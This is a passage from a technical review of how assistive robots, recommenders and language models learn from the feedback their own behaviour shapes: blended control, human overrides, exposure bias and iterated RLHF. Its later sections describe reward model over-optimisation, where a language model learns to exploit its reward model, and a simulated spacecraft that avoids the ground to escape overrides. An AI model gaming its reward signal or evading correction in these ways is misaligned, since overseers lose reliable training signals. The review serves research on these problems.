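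The model seems to conflict with the results of Smith and colleagues, whose robots learned better from executed blends than from the person's corrections alone. The difference is that their β isn't fixed. They calculate it as

β = f(S, M) × f(C, M), with f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

S is the similarity between the person's direction and the robot's, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). C is the robot's confidence and M is the size of the person's push, both from 0 to 1. With C at 0.9, a gentle push of 0.1 in the robot's direction gives a β of 0.94, and a push of 0.3 gives 0.64. A gentle push at right angles to the robot's direction gives about 0.002. When the person and the robot disagree, the executed blend soon becomes almost identical to the person's command. The blend differs from the command mainly where they already agree about the direction, and there the robot's share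 can smooth out a shaky hand.

Smith and colleagues also drew half of the training examples from demonstrations that people had recorded before any blending. Training on executed motion is therefore much safer if the robot gives way when the person disagrees and the dataset keeps a core of unassisted demonstrations. It remains risky when a person who disagrees doesn't push.

### When the help changes the commands

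Training on commands gave the right answer in the illustration because the simulated person pushed just as they would have without a robot. Real people adjust their pushing to the help they get, even when their goal stays the same (a later section covers goals that shift).

In a user test of navigation aids in *Robot Trajectron V2*, participants found one method "too aggressive" and said it took them along routes they didn't want. Its paths were shorter, but the trips took longer and required more input in total.

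In the illustration, suppose the person holds the arm at exactly 20 centimetres. With β = 0.5, the robot pulls back towards 0 with a strength of 20, so the person has to push forward with 20 to keep the arm still. Software that models a person's push as proportional to the distance left will place the goal another 20 centimetres ahead, at 40. In the next session the robot pulls towards 40, the person holds it back, and the software places the goal at 0. The estimate keeps jumping between 0 and 40. In general, each session multiplies the error in the estimate by −β/(1 − β), so the swings shrink if β is below 0.5 and grow if it is above.

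| What the person does (β = 0.5, true goal 20 cm) | Goal learned from where the arm stopped | Goal learned from the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in proportion to the distance left | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Pushes as hard as it takes to hold the arm on the goal | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| Lets go, and the arm returns to the old goal | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The stopping place is the right signal if the person fully overcomes the robot, and the command is the right signal if they ignore the robot. If the log contains both signals and β, an engineer can at least check which description of the person's behavior fits better.

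Other people may stop giving input once they trust the robot to recognise a task, which Jonnavittula and colleagues name as a limitation of SARI. One participant in their first study reported doing nothing by the end while the arm carried on correctly. SARI's training target is the person's command, so storing those moments unchanged trains the policy to output zero. If half the records for some stretch of the path show a full push and half show none, the best fit is half a push, and the robot gets weaker at the tasks it does best. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing only sessions in which the person corrected the robot, but SARI doesn't do this.

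People also learn what makes the automation work. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants shared control of a robotic hand that closed by itself when it was in a suitable position. Over five two-handed tasks, their times improved quickly in the first trials and then levelled off. The researchers think people had mainly learned how to position the hand so that the automatic grasp would succeed, rather than the tasks themselves. Commands recorded in such sessions partly reflect what triggers the grasp, so a system trained on them may learn its own requirements as if they were the user's preferences.

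Users give some commands only to correct the robot's mistakes. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an arm that reaches for a cup under a shelf. The robot has never trained with a shelf there, so it moves up and hits the shelf, and the user pushes down to free the arm. A robot retrained on a record of only the user's commands learns to go down at that spot, although a good path would never have gone there.

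The ILSA system rewrites the record of each session before training on it. Suppose the robot moves the arm 15 centimetres forward and 10 up, and the user then pushes it 10 down. ILSA replaces both movements with a straight line from the start of the robot's movement to the end of the user's correction, which is 15 centimetres straight forward. It then generates artificial user commands to match the new path, and retrains after every session.

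In a study with 20 people and two long household tasks, ILSA was faster than unassisted steering and, unlike a fixed version of the assistance, kept improving with use. However, the straight line to the point where the user's correction stopped is a guess. It assumes that the user wanted the arm to end up there and that nothing stands in between. The arm never travelled along that line, so we can't confirm the guess from the log.

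### Modelling how the person thinks the controls work

A person can also push wrongly because they misjudge the device. Suppose someone believes that a full push moves the arm at 10 centimetres a second, but with the robot's help it moves at 20. To cover 20 centimetres they push for two seconds, and the arm travels 40. If they don't correct it in time, software that infers the goal from the path will place it at 40 centimetres. Software that infers the goal from the command will make the same mistake if it uses the arm's real speed. To get the correct goal of 20 centimetres, it has to use the speed the person believed.

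Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for estimating such beliefs. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability, in the person's mind, that action a in state s leads to state s′. The method assumes a noisily rational chooser who judges each action by its long-run value, Q, according to this mental model:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

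R is the reward and γ is a discount factor. E is the average over the outcomes the person expects under T, not the ones the real device produces. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that T matches the device's real response and infers R. Reddy and colleagues instead give participants tasks with a known R and search for the T that makes the participants' actions most probable.

One task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their pushes do. If the only target is a cup, the belief that every push leads straight to the cup explains any behaviour. With several targets, that explanation fails because the same push can't lead to all of them.

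Once the software has T, it can infer the person's goals in new tasks from actions that look like mistakes. It can also help directly by finding the result the person expected and taking the action that comes closest to producing it.

Twelve people tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, they crashed often and played as if they underestimated gravity. The method's best fit to their actions was a slower version of the game. With the method's help, they landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

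The method assumes that the person's beliefs about how the device responds stay fixed, and Reddy and colleagues estimated those beliefs from play without assistance. An assisting robot affects that response, and its effect changes with every retraining, so the person's beliefs may be out of date after each update. The mental models were also simple, with at most seven adjustable parameters in the continuous tasks.

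*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) estimates how a person responds to the robot while it is helping. It starts with five candidate models of the person. The simplest describes someone who acts as if there were no robot. Each of the others describes someone who expects the robot to give the best assistance to the person in the previous model, and who responds to that.

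Several times a second, the software predicts where the device would go under each candidate, given the robot's known action, and measures the gap ρ_j between the prediction for candidate j and the actual movement. It then updates a running total E_j and turns the totals into probabilities:

E_j ← λE_j + ρ_j, and p_j = exp(−cE_j) / Σ_i exp(−cE_i)

The constant c sets how strongly the gaps count, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old evidence loses weight. The method uses the movement and the robot's share of it, so it doesn't need a record of the person's input.

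In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, one simulated person followed the third candidate model 83 per cent of the time. After a minute, the software ranked that model first but gave it a probability of only 36 per cent. Estimates were much closer to the true values in a simpler test system. The simulated people were all based on the same five candidate models, so the tests don't show what happens with someone who fits none of them. The researchers set λ to 1, so old evidence never lost weight, and a person who changed their habits halfway through would have been hard to track.

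Both methods assume that the goal is known while they estimate how the person responds. Estimating the two together is much harder, since a strange push could come from an unusual goal or a mistaken belief. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, a method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but far worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

For an assistive arm, this suggests agreeing on a few goals with the user, then recording sessions in which they pursue those goals with the help at its usual strength. The user should already have had some practice, since people adapted quickly to the robotic hand. The software could then keep its model of the person's responses fixed while it infers goals from everyday sessions. The sessions with agreed goals could be repeated whenever retraining noticeably changes the help. Neither study tested this with real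 people being assisted by a robot.

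## Reading corrections, and reading silence

Many assistants act alone while the person watches, and the person takes over only when something looks wrong. In the blending equation, β is 1 until the intervention and 0 while the person is in control. Apart from the corrections, nearly everything in the log is the system's own behaviour. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned, and they were in control for only about 40,000 of roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

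Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table and carries a glass towards the edge. The person does nothing for six seconds, then takes the controls and steers the glass inwards. The override shows that they found something unacceptable, and the steering shows one fix they could manage in a hurry. The mistake happened somewhere in those six seconds, but the log doesn't mark when. The rest of the session is silence, meaning stretches with no override. During these, the person may have approved, been waiting to see what happened, or been looking at their phone.

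Methods for learning from such logs differ in what they take each moment to mean.

| Method | The correction | The moments before it | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the corrections | An example to copy | No role | No role |
| Penalise overrides | Neutral | A penalty, weaker further back | Neutral |
| Treat silence as approval | An example to copy | Left out, up to a cut-off | An example to copy |
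| Model the decision to intervene | An example to copy | The same as any other silence | Evidence that depends on effort and expectations |
| Spread the correction forward | Better than the system's action, now and in the next predicted states | No role | No role |

### Copying only the corrections

HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, trains the policy π only on the steps where the person was in control. It minimises

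−Σ log π(a_H | s), summed over the override steps.

The labels come from the person alone, although the system's behaviour still decides which states they cover.

Copying a person's corrections teaches the policy to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the correction learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier. The policy also copies the person's clumsiness at the controls.

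### A penalty for being overridden

Luo and colleagues learn from the timing of overrides instead. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an override and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that incurs the least penalty. This kind of learning also counts later rewards, discounted by γ per step, so earlier actions are penalised too and nobody has to decide which step was the mistake. With γ = 0.9, an action five steps before the penalised one receives −0.59, and one twenty steps before it receives −0.12.

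The method assumes that people are more likely to step in after a bad action. In the simulations, the supervisor overrode with a probability of 95 per cent if its own action was better than the robot's by more than a margin δ, and 5 per cent otherwise. The policy that decides what is better can differ from the policy that does the steering, just as a passenger may recognise bad driving without being able to drive. Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy, with value V, falls short of the best possible value V* by at most

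min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_steer) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V_judge and V_steer are the values of the policies the person uses to judge and to steer, and ε is how often the learned policy departs from them. The matching bound for imitation contains only V* − V_steer, so the penalty has an advantage when people judge better than they steer.

On a simulated hopping robot, the method trained a policy to 108 with a supervisor that scored about 15, on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100. A policy trained to copy the same supervisor's corrections scored 25. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, average scores fell from 78 to 35 when the overrides came at random times, which supports the assumption about timing. But the hopping robot still averaged 91 with random overrides. Random penalties don't show which actions are bad, so part of that score must come from something else, perhaps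 the supervisor's own moves in the training data. On a real robot arm with a human operator, the method learned to insert a peg every time after about 20 minutes.

### Treating silence as approval

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses the steps where nobody intervened. It turns both the interventions and their absence into constraints on the learner's value function, which estimates how good each action is. In a driving task, the system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

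Other methods copy the unchallenged actions directly. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, describe two of these, called IWR and Sirius, which use the robot's own actions as labels wherever the person did not intervene, with different weights. The loss is

−Σ w log π(a | s), summed over all steps,

where w is the weight and a is the executed action, whoever chose it. For most of the data this is the matching assumption, with the same defect as retraining a decoder on its own cursor path: if nobody ever overrides, retraining changes nothing, and any mistake that the person let pass stays in.

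The moments before an override need separate treatment because the person was silent then too, and copying those moments would teach the arm to carry the glass towards the edge. According to *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), the method of Spencer and colleagues therefore needs a carefully tuned cut-off to decide which actions would have led to an override. A cut-off that is too short leaves part of the mistake among the examples to copy, while one that is too long discards good behaviour.

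Peng and colleagues avoid the cut-off by giving silent steps no label. At each override they train a value function Q towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the system proposed. At every step, silent or not, they also train it towards

Q(s, a) = γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. An unchallenged action then gets its value from where it led. With this method, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to avoid obstacles or follow a person within 15 minutes, with no reward function and no earlier training.

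### Modelling the decision to intervene

Whether someone steps in depends on more than the robot's action. Korkmaz and Bıyık compare a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter with the same robot moving towards a plastic one. People expect a collision in both cases, but they are more likely to intervene for the glass. The model gives the probability of an override as

P(override | s) = E[ Φ( Q(s, a_H) − E[Q(s, â)] − c ) ]

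Here a_H is what the person would do, â is what they expect the robot to do, and Q measures how good each is. The effort of intervening is c, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability.

Suppose c = 1. If the person's own action would be better than the expected one by 2, they step in with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If the two are equally good, they step in 16 per cent of the time. If c = 3, perhaps because the controls are across the room, these figures fall to 16 and 0.1 per cent. The person is then silent most of the time whether the expected action is good or bad, so their silence is only weak evidence that it is good.

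The method trains the policy together with a second network that predicts what the person expects, and needs no reward function. It assumes that the person is noisily rational, so the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of the probabilities with which the person would choose them. The loss at each step is

−½ [ν log p + (1 − ν) log(1 − p)] − ½ ν log π(a_H | s)

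where p is the predicted probability of an override and ν is 1 if one happened and 0 if not. The first part learns from every step, including the silent ones, and the second copies the corrections.

In this model, the person decides whether to correct the robot before seeing its next move. Their silence is therefore evidence about the move they expected. If the robot does something surprising, their silence at that moment doesn't mean they approve of it.

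Ten people tested the model on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole. They intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than always guessing "no override", and better than a neural network trained on their earlier behaviour. It also did well in the simulations, but there the same model had generated the overrides, which favoured it. The researchers set c by hand for each task, with values from 3 to 150, so it does not measure anyone's effort. The model also uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers, and it assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour correctly.

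### Spreading a correction to predicted states

A correction covers only the states that the person steered through. The robot would have gone elsewhere, and it may still go there next time. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, have the system draw its predicted path for the next second, or ten steps, so that the person can object before anything goes wrong. If the person takes over, the method assumes that they would prefer their action a_H to the system's action a_R in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. For each such state s̃ the loss is

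−log σ( b [log π(a_H | s̃) − log π(a_R | s̃)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry model with b log π as the score, where b is a constant set to 0.1. The method adds the usual loss for copying corrections.

The choice of the horizon L is a compromise. If a car is heading for a traffic cone and the person steers left, steering left is probably still right a few steps further along the predicted path, but after a full second it might take the car off the road. Cai and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall is of order √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist, where ε is the training error. A longer horizon lowers δ_dist, the mismatch between the states in the data and the states the policy visits, but raises δ_pref, the error in the assumed preferences. In a driving simulator, performance was best at L = 4.

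With a real person supervising, the learned policy completed 76 per cent of routes after 10,000 steps, against 46 per cent for the next best method. The person drove for 29 per cent of the steps instead of 49. In a test with a simulated supervisor, success fell from 81 to 36 per cent when the system ignored the rejected action a_R and only copied a_H in the predicted states. The method assumes that the correction is optimal. It doesn't learn from silence, but the displayed path would make silence easier to interpret, because the person has had a chance to see what they are allowing.

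### Avoiding overrides does not single out a policy

Several of these methods aim at a policy that the person rarely overrides. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show what this aim leaves undecided. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting less. The possible d form a polytope, a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the person overrides action a in state s, a policy's override rate is

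I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The override rate is linear in d, so the policies with the lowest rate make up a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or a whole side. These policies all have the same rate, so override data can't rank them.

The size of the face depends on when the person intervenes. If they override every departure from the best action, the face is a single corner, and avoiding overrides is enough to find the best policy. If they intervene only to prevent one kind of accident, the face contains many policies, most of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues simulate a spacecraft whose supervisor intervenes only when it descends too fast near the ground. When trained with the override penalty alone, the craft never landed, because it learned to stay away from the ground, where it could be overridden.

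They also prove that, once the penalty has ruled out avoidable overrides, RLIF amounts to learning with a reward of zero plus a preference for randomness. A cleverer rule for choosing a policy cannot solve the problem in general. Whenever the face contains more than one possibility, any rule that always picks the same one is wrong for some goal the person might have, so the missing information has to come from outside the overrides.

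Their remedy, RIFT, takes it from a prior policy π₀, such as one trained on demonstrations. It maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ) ]

where KL measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the prior's, and ω sets the cost of departing. As an illustration, reduce the spacecraft's task to one choice, and let the prior crash 65 per cent of the time, land 30 per cent and hover 5 per cent. The overrides rule out crashing. With a very small ω, RIFT keeps the prior's proportions among the remaining options, so it lands 86 per cent of the time. The bare penalty has no reason to prefer landing and splits evenly.

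In simulated landing, running and walking tasks, RIFT did better than RLIF across many kinds of supervisor, most clearly when the overrides were uninformative. It also coped with delayed and mistaken overrides. No human subjects took part. An artificial prior trained only on the override signal succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed it, because the prior held no information about the task beyond that signal. When an assistant retrains repeatedly, a prior trained on data the assistant helped to produce would reintroduce its earlier guesses as if they were independent evidence, so unassisted demonstrations are a better source for the prior.

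### How people actually step in

In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people supervised the robot arm on three tasks, for about 2,000 attempts. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every step. When people overrode the robot, its action was about as good, relative to the best one, as at other times, but progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed in the preceding steps. Penalising the last action therefore often penalises one that was no worse than those around it, and a method that uses only the current state misses what the person reacted to.

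The corrections were rough. Finishing the task after a correction needed, on average, 3.16 times as many steps as finishing after the best action. For demonstrations by people, the ratio was 1.91. About 30 per cent of the takeovers left the robot further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, where chance would give 50.

These figures compare corrections with the quickest route to the goal, but people may care about other things. In the study, corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot settled on, such as grasping an object from the other side. Someone who prefers that side would score badly without having made a mistake. So the study is strong evidence against treating corrections as optimal movements to copy, but weaker evidence that corrections misrepresent what people want.

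Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by treating a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method adds a bonus b to the reward r at override steps and trains two value functions:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_hint(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows Q_hint, but the value of the next state always comes from Q_task, which contains no bonus. With a single value function, the step before an override would gain γb in value, which would reward the robot for reaching states where it has to be overridden. In a small grid world, this left the learner stuck. Peng and colleagues' equation seems vulnerable to a similar problem, since the correction's +1 can raise the value of a step into an override state, but their robots still learned.

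A two-armed robot using the method succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts to put a bottle into a backpack pocket and 70 per cent of attempts to pour coffee beans, compared with 0 and 30 per cent without the bonus. It also needed fewer interventions. But the method requires r, a signal that the task has succeeded, so it can help a robot do a known task better but doesn't suit an assistant that doesn't know the goal and therefore has no such signal.

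Experience also affects when people intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels where the researchers had planted failures at known points. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. Experienced operators gave the robot time to recover, and one participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck. Each person could intervene only once per tunnel, which may have encouraged waiting. The planted failure in one tunnel was subtle, because the robot kept moving but went back into a passage it had already explored. Only a few people noticed and corrected it.

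### What a silence is worth

The following numbers are an illustration. The system takes an action that has an even chance of being what the person wants. If it is, the person stays silent 95 per cent of the time. An attentive person lets an unwanted action pass 10 per cent of the time, an inattentive one 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was wanted, given silence, is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90 per cent for the attentive person, and

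0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent for the inattentive one.

The inference from an override depends much less on how attentive the person is. The probability that the action was unwanted is 0.90 / 0.95, or 95 per cent, if the attentive person overrides it, and 0.40 / 0.45, or 89 per cent, if the inattentive one does.

Long silences are easy to overrate. If each silence from the inattentive person were a separate decision, ten of them would raise the probability that the system's behaviour was wanted to 99 per cent. But lapses in attention come in stretches. Suppose there is an even chance that the person is either watching attentively throughout or out of the room throughout, and that the behaviour is either wanted or unwanted for the whole period. One silent step then raises the probability that it was wanted to 64 per cent, and two raise it to 65. After that the probability falls back towards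 50, because a very long silence mostly suggests that nobody is there. If a training set counts each silent step as a separate approval, the apparent evidence of approval keeps growing as the silence continues.

### Estimating attentiveness

The most direct method is to plant errors, as Jiang and colleagues did. The person and the engineer agree on a goal, and during the session the arm occasionally starts a harmless wrong move, such as reaching for the other cup. The calculation uses the share of these moves that the person lets pass. Estimating that share well takes a fair number of planted errors. If someone misses 4 out of 20, the estimate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. In the illustration, the value of a silence would then be between 94 and 69 per cent. The same sessions show how often the person overrides correct moves.

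The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter. People react to a robot that stalls, but they may miss an arm moving smoothly to the wrong object because it doesn't look stuck. A rate measured on obvious failures would make silence look more reliable than it is.

The system can instead stop at randomly chosen silent moments and ask whether its last action was right. If the person rejects 12 of 100 such actions, about 88 per cent of the actions met with silence were right, and the estimate doesn't need Bayes' rule. The question draws attention to the action, so the system should ask about actions it has already taken. People may not mind being asked, since most participants in the tunnel study preferred the robot to ask for help.

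Ordinary logs allow a rougher estimate. Teegavarapu and colleagues model the chance of an override as one constant when recent progress is below a threshold and another constant otherwise. On held-out data, 17.5 per cent of the overrides this model predicted were real, and it predicted 61 per cent of those that happened. The figures for a model based on the quality of the current action were 11 and 45 per cent. Neither model can determine whether a particular silence was a lapse. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one set of constants for everybody. Fitting them to each person would show how often that person lets a stall continue, but it would not separate patience from inattention, and it requires a known goal against which to measure progress.

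Operators can also report on themselves. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that lets people who monitor robots remotely annotate their own attention profiles, intended for both long watches and short checks after an alert. Such reports need to be checked against planted errors. In the tunnel study, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts, but their interventions were not significantly better than leaving the robot alone.

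Attention also changes with use, so a single measurement goes out of date. Overrides should become rarer as a robot improves, as Luo and colleagues saw with a simulated supervisor whose attention stayed constant. But a real person also overrides less often when they stop watching. If the person still catches planted errors as often as before, the robot has probably improved. If they catch fewer, the engineer should give the recent silences less weight in the next retraining.

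## Learning preferences from options the system chose or wrote

Someone who picks a film or marks the better of two answers has made a decision, which is easier to interpret than silence. But a preference model trained on these choices learns only about options that some version of the system showed or wrote.

### Items that never get a chance

Recommenders learn mostly from clicks, views and watch time. As *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains, these records cover only the items users saw, so a missing click doesn't necessarily mean dislike. Treating it as dislike produces exposure bias. A film the recommender never showed gets a low score, so the recommender still doesn't show it, and the next round of data again contains no clicks on it.

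For example, a recommender might choose at random in each of 100 sessions whether to include film A or film B among the titles on the screen, with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of B.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 90 | 10 |
| Times chosen | 45 | 6 |
| Choices per showing | 50% | 60% |
| Choices divided by propensity | 45 / 0.9 = 50 | 6 / 0.1 = 60 |

In raw clicks, film A leads film B by 45 to 6. If the recommender now always shows the film with more clicks, another 100 sessions bring the count to about 95 to 6, and B is never shown again. If it instead divides each round's showings in proportion to the previous round's clicks, B's share rises from 10 to 12 per cent in the next round. The odds of showing B grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so even if people really do choose B more often, B takes about 12 rounds to reach half the sessions.

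The last row of the table uses inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each choice by the probability with which the system showed the option. In general, the method estimates how often people would choose what a new policy shows them:

R = (1/N) Σ (π(i) / b_i) × chosen_i

N is the number of sessions in the log, and the sum runs over all of them. In each session, i is the film shown, b_i is its propensity, π(i) is the probability that the new policy would show it, and chosen_i is 1 if the person chose it and 0 otherwise. For a policy that always shows B, the estimate is (6 / 0.1) / 100, or 60 per cent, although no such policy has ever run.

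However, weighting doesn't add information. With only ten showings, B's rate has a standard error of about 15 points, compared with about 5 for A. The estimated advantage of B is 10 points with a standard error of 16, so it could easily be due to chance. If two of the six people who chose B had picked something else, its rate would be 40 per cent. Detecting a difference of 10 points with reasonable confidence would take about 200 showings of each film. The recommender also has to keep showing some low-ranked items at random so that every propensity stays above zero, and it has to record the probabilities.

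Equal exposure would not remove every distortion either. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes over-exposure, where some items appear more often, from competition, where some items tend to appear next to strong or weak alternatives. Suppose people like A and B equally, so that exp(score) is 3 for both in the formula for the noisily rational chooser. If the other titles on the screen add up to 2 when B appears and 3 when A appears, people choose B 3/5 of the time and A 3/6 of the time, which gives the 60 and 50 per cent in the table. Dividing by each film's propensity would not reveal that competition caused the gap. A model of choice among the titles on the screen would reveal it, which is one reason to log the whole list. According to earlier work that the 2025 paper cites, such models can reduce both kinds of exposure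 bias.

### When the propensities are missing

Many platforms never recorded what they showed, so engineers have to estimate it. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) estimates the probability that each item reached the user, and *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) reweights clicks to compensate for popularity. Some items are popular because they are good, so dividing their clicks by their popularity can penalise quality.

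It is hard to tell whether such corrections work. According to *BPL* (2025), they often improve predictions for items shown to users at random but reduce accuracy in ordinary use. Part of that loss may come from the test, because an ordinary test set contains choices made from the old system's screens, so a model scores lower for correcting that system's bias. Doing well on random screens also has limited value, because they contain many items that no sensible recommender would offer.

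Tests that include retraining would be more convincing, but they are rare. In a survey of work on popularity bias, 115 of 127 studies used only past data and never updated the model. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining. Fourteen used only simulations, seven used only live experiments with users, and three used both. Five of the 24 used some form of reweighting, and two of those ran live experiments. Thirteen of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rate, which doesn't show whether the model learned more accurate preferences.

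### What simulated loops do to variety

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recommenders over two simulated years of use, with monthly retraining. The simulations started from real Amazon purchases and real listening records from the music service Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose without the recommender.

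At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon. However, each user's consumption became less varied over time at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The researchers attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop, but at least some of it must come from the simulated users' own habits. When they chose alone, 40 per cent of their candidates were currently popular items and another 40 per cent were items they had chosen often before.

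The effect on total consumption depended on the algorithm and the market. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales. On Amazon, one recommender raised it from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. On Last.fm the changes were small, and a method that recommends items similar to those a user already chose left total consumption more varied than the other methods did.

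### The cycle for language models

A recommender selects from a catalogue, but a language model writes the options itself. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an ongoing process in production systems, where developers rarely run it only once. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the data grow with every round:

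1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current language model.
2. Ask a person which answer is better, and add the comparison to the dataset.
3. Retrain the reward model on the whole dataset, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Train the language model π to maximise E[r(y)] − ω KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and go back to step 1.

The KL penalty works as in RIFT, except that the reference, π_ref, is usually the language model from before this training began.

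Repeating the cycle is meant to prevent over-optimisation. After a single pass, the reward model has been trained only on the starting model's answers. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, including new kinds that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

A theorem by Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, helps to explain why new comparisons should reduce this. They developed it for transferring a reward model between settings, for example from English to Korean. If ε is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people would reject, then

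ε_new ≤ ε_old + (K/2) × W

where W is the distance between the old answers and the new ones, and K is the fastest rate at which scores can change between similar answers. With K = 1 and W = 0.4, the error could be up to 20 points higher on the new answers. Collecting comparisons on the current model's answers brings W close to zero. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual increase may be much smaller.

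### Four rounds with a stand-in for people

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle four times. Their models were small by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people and also served as the measure of the answers' true quality. In each round it labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

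| Design choice | Options compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The latest round, a sample of fixed size from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling everything worked best |
| Reward model to train against | The latest one, or a combination of all rounds' models | Little difference, although combinations did better with the larger reward model |
| Starting point for the language model | The original model, the last round's model, or a point between the two | The original model was the most reliable and the last round's model the worst |

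In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it no longer collapsed in any of the versions that restarted from the original model, even when the language model moved just as far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model's scores and true quality remained after the fourth.

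Some of pooling's advantage comes from having more data, because the reward model trained on up to four times as many comparisons. The fixed-size sample, also drawn from all the rounds, was only slightly better than the latest round alone.

Continuing from the last round's model failed because the damage carried over. That model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth. When training restarted from the original model each time, with data chosen the same way, the model improved in every round. So fresh comparisons can correct the reward model without also repairing a language model that has already learned to exploit it.

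Using a model in place of people makes the experiment affordable and gives an exact measure of success. It also leaves out any mistakes that human raters share, because the stand-in's judgment is correct by definition. If people tend to prefer confident wording to accurate wording, this kind of loop would teach the language model to sound confident, and a test with this design would count that as success.

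### Reusing old comparisons

New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old ones. For a comparison with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, their weight is

w = π_now(y⁺) π_now(y⁻) / (π_old(y⁺) π_old(y⁻))

The idea is the same as in the film example, with the old model's probability of writing an answer as the propensity. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write the preferred answer, and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. The software retrains the reward model with these weights, continues training the language model, and repeats both steps.

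The main experiments again used another reward model in place of people. Across four language models, three stages of this procedure raised the share of summaries judged better than a reference summary by 9 to 28 percentage points compared with standard RLHF. In a chatbot task the gain was about 3 points. The 28-point gain is partly due to standard RLHF doing unusually badly with that model, where a simpler method also beat standard RLHF by more than 17 points.

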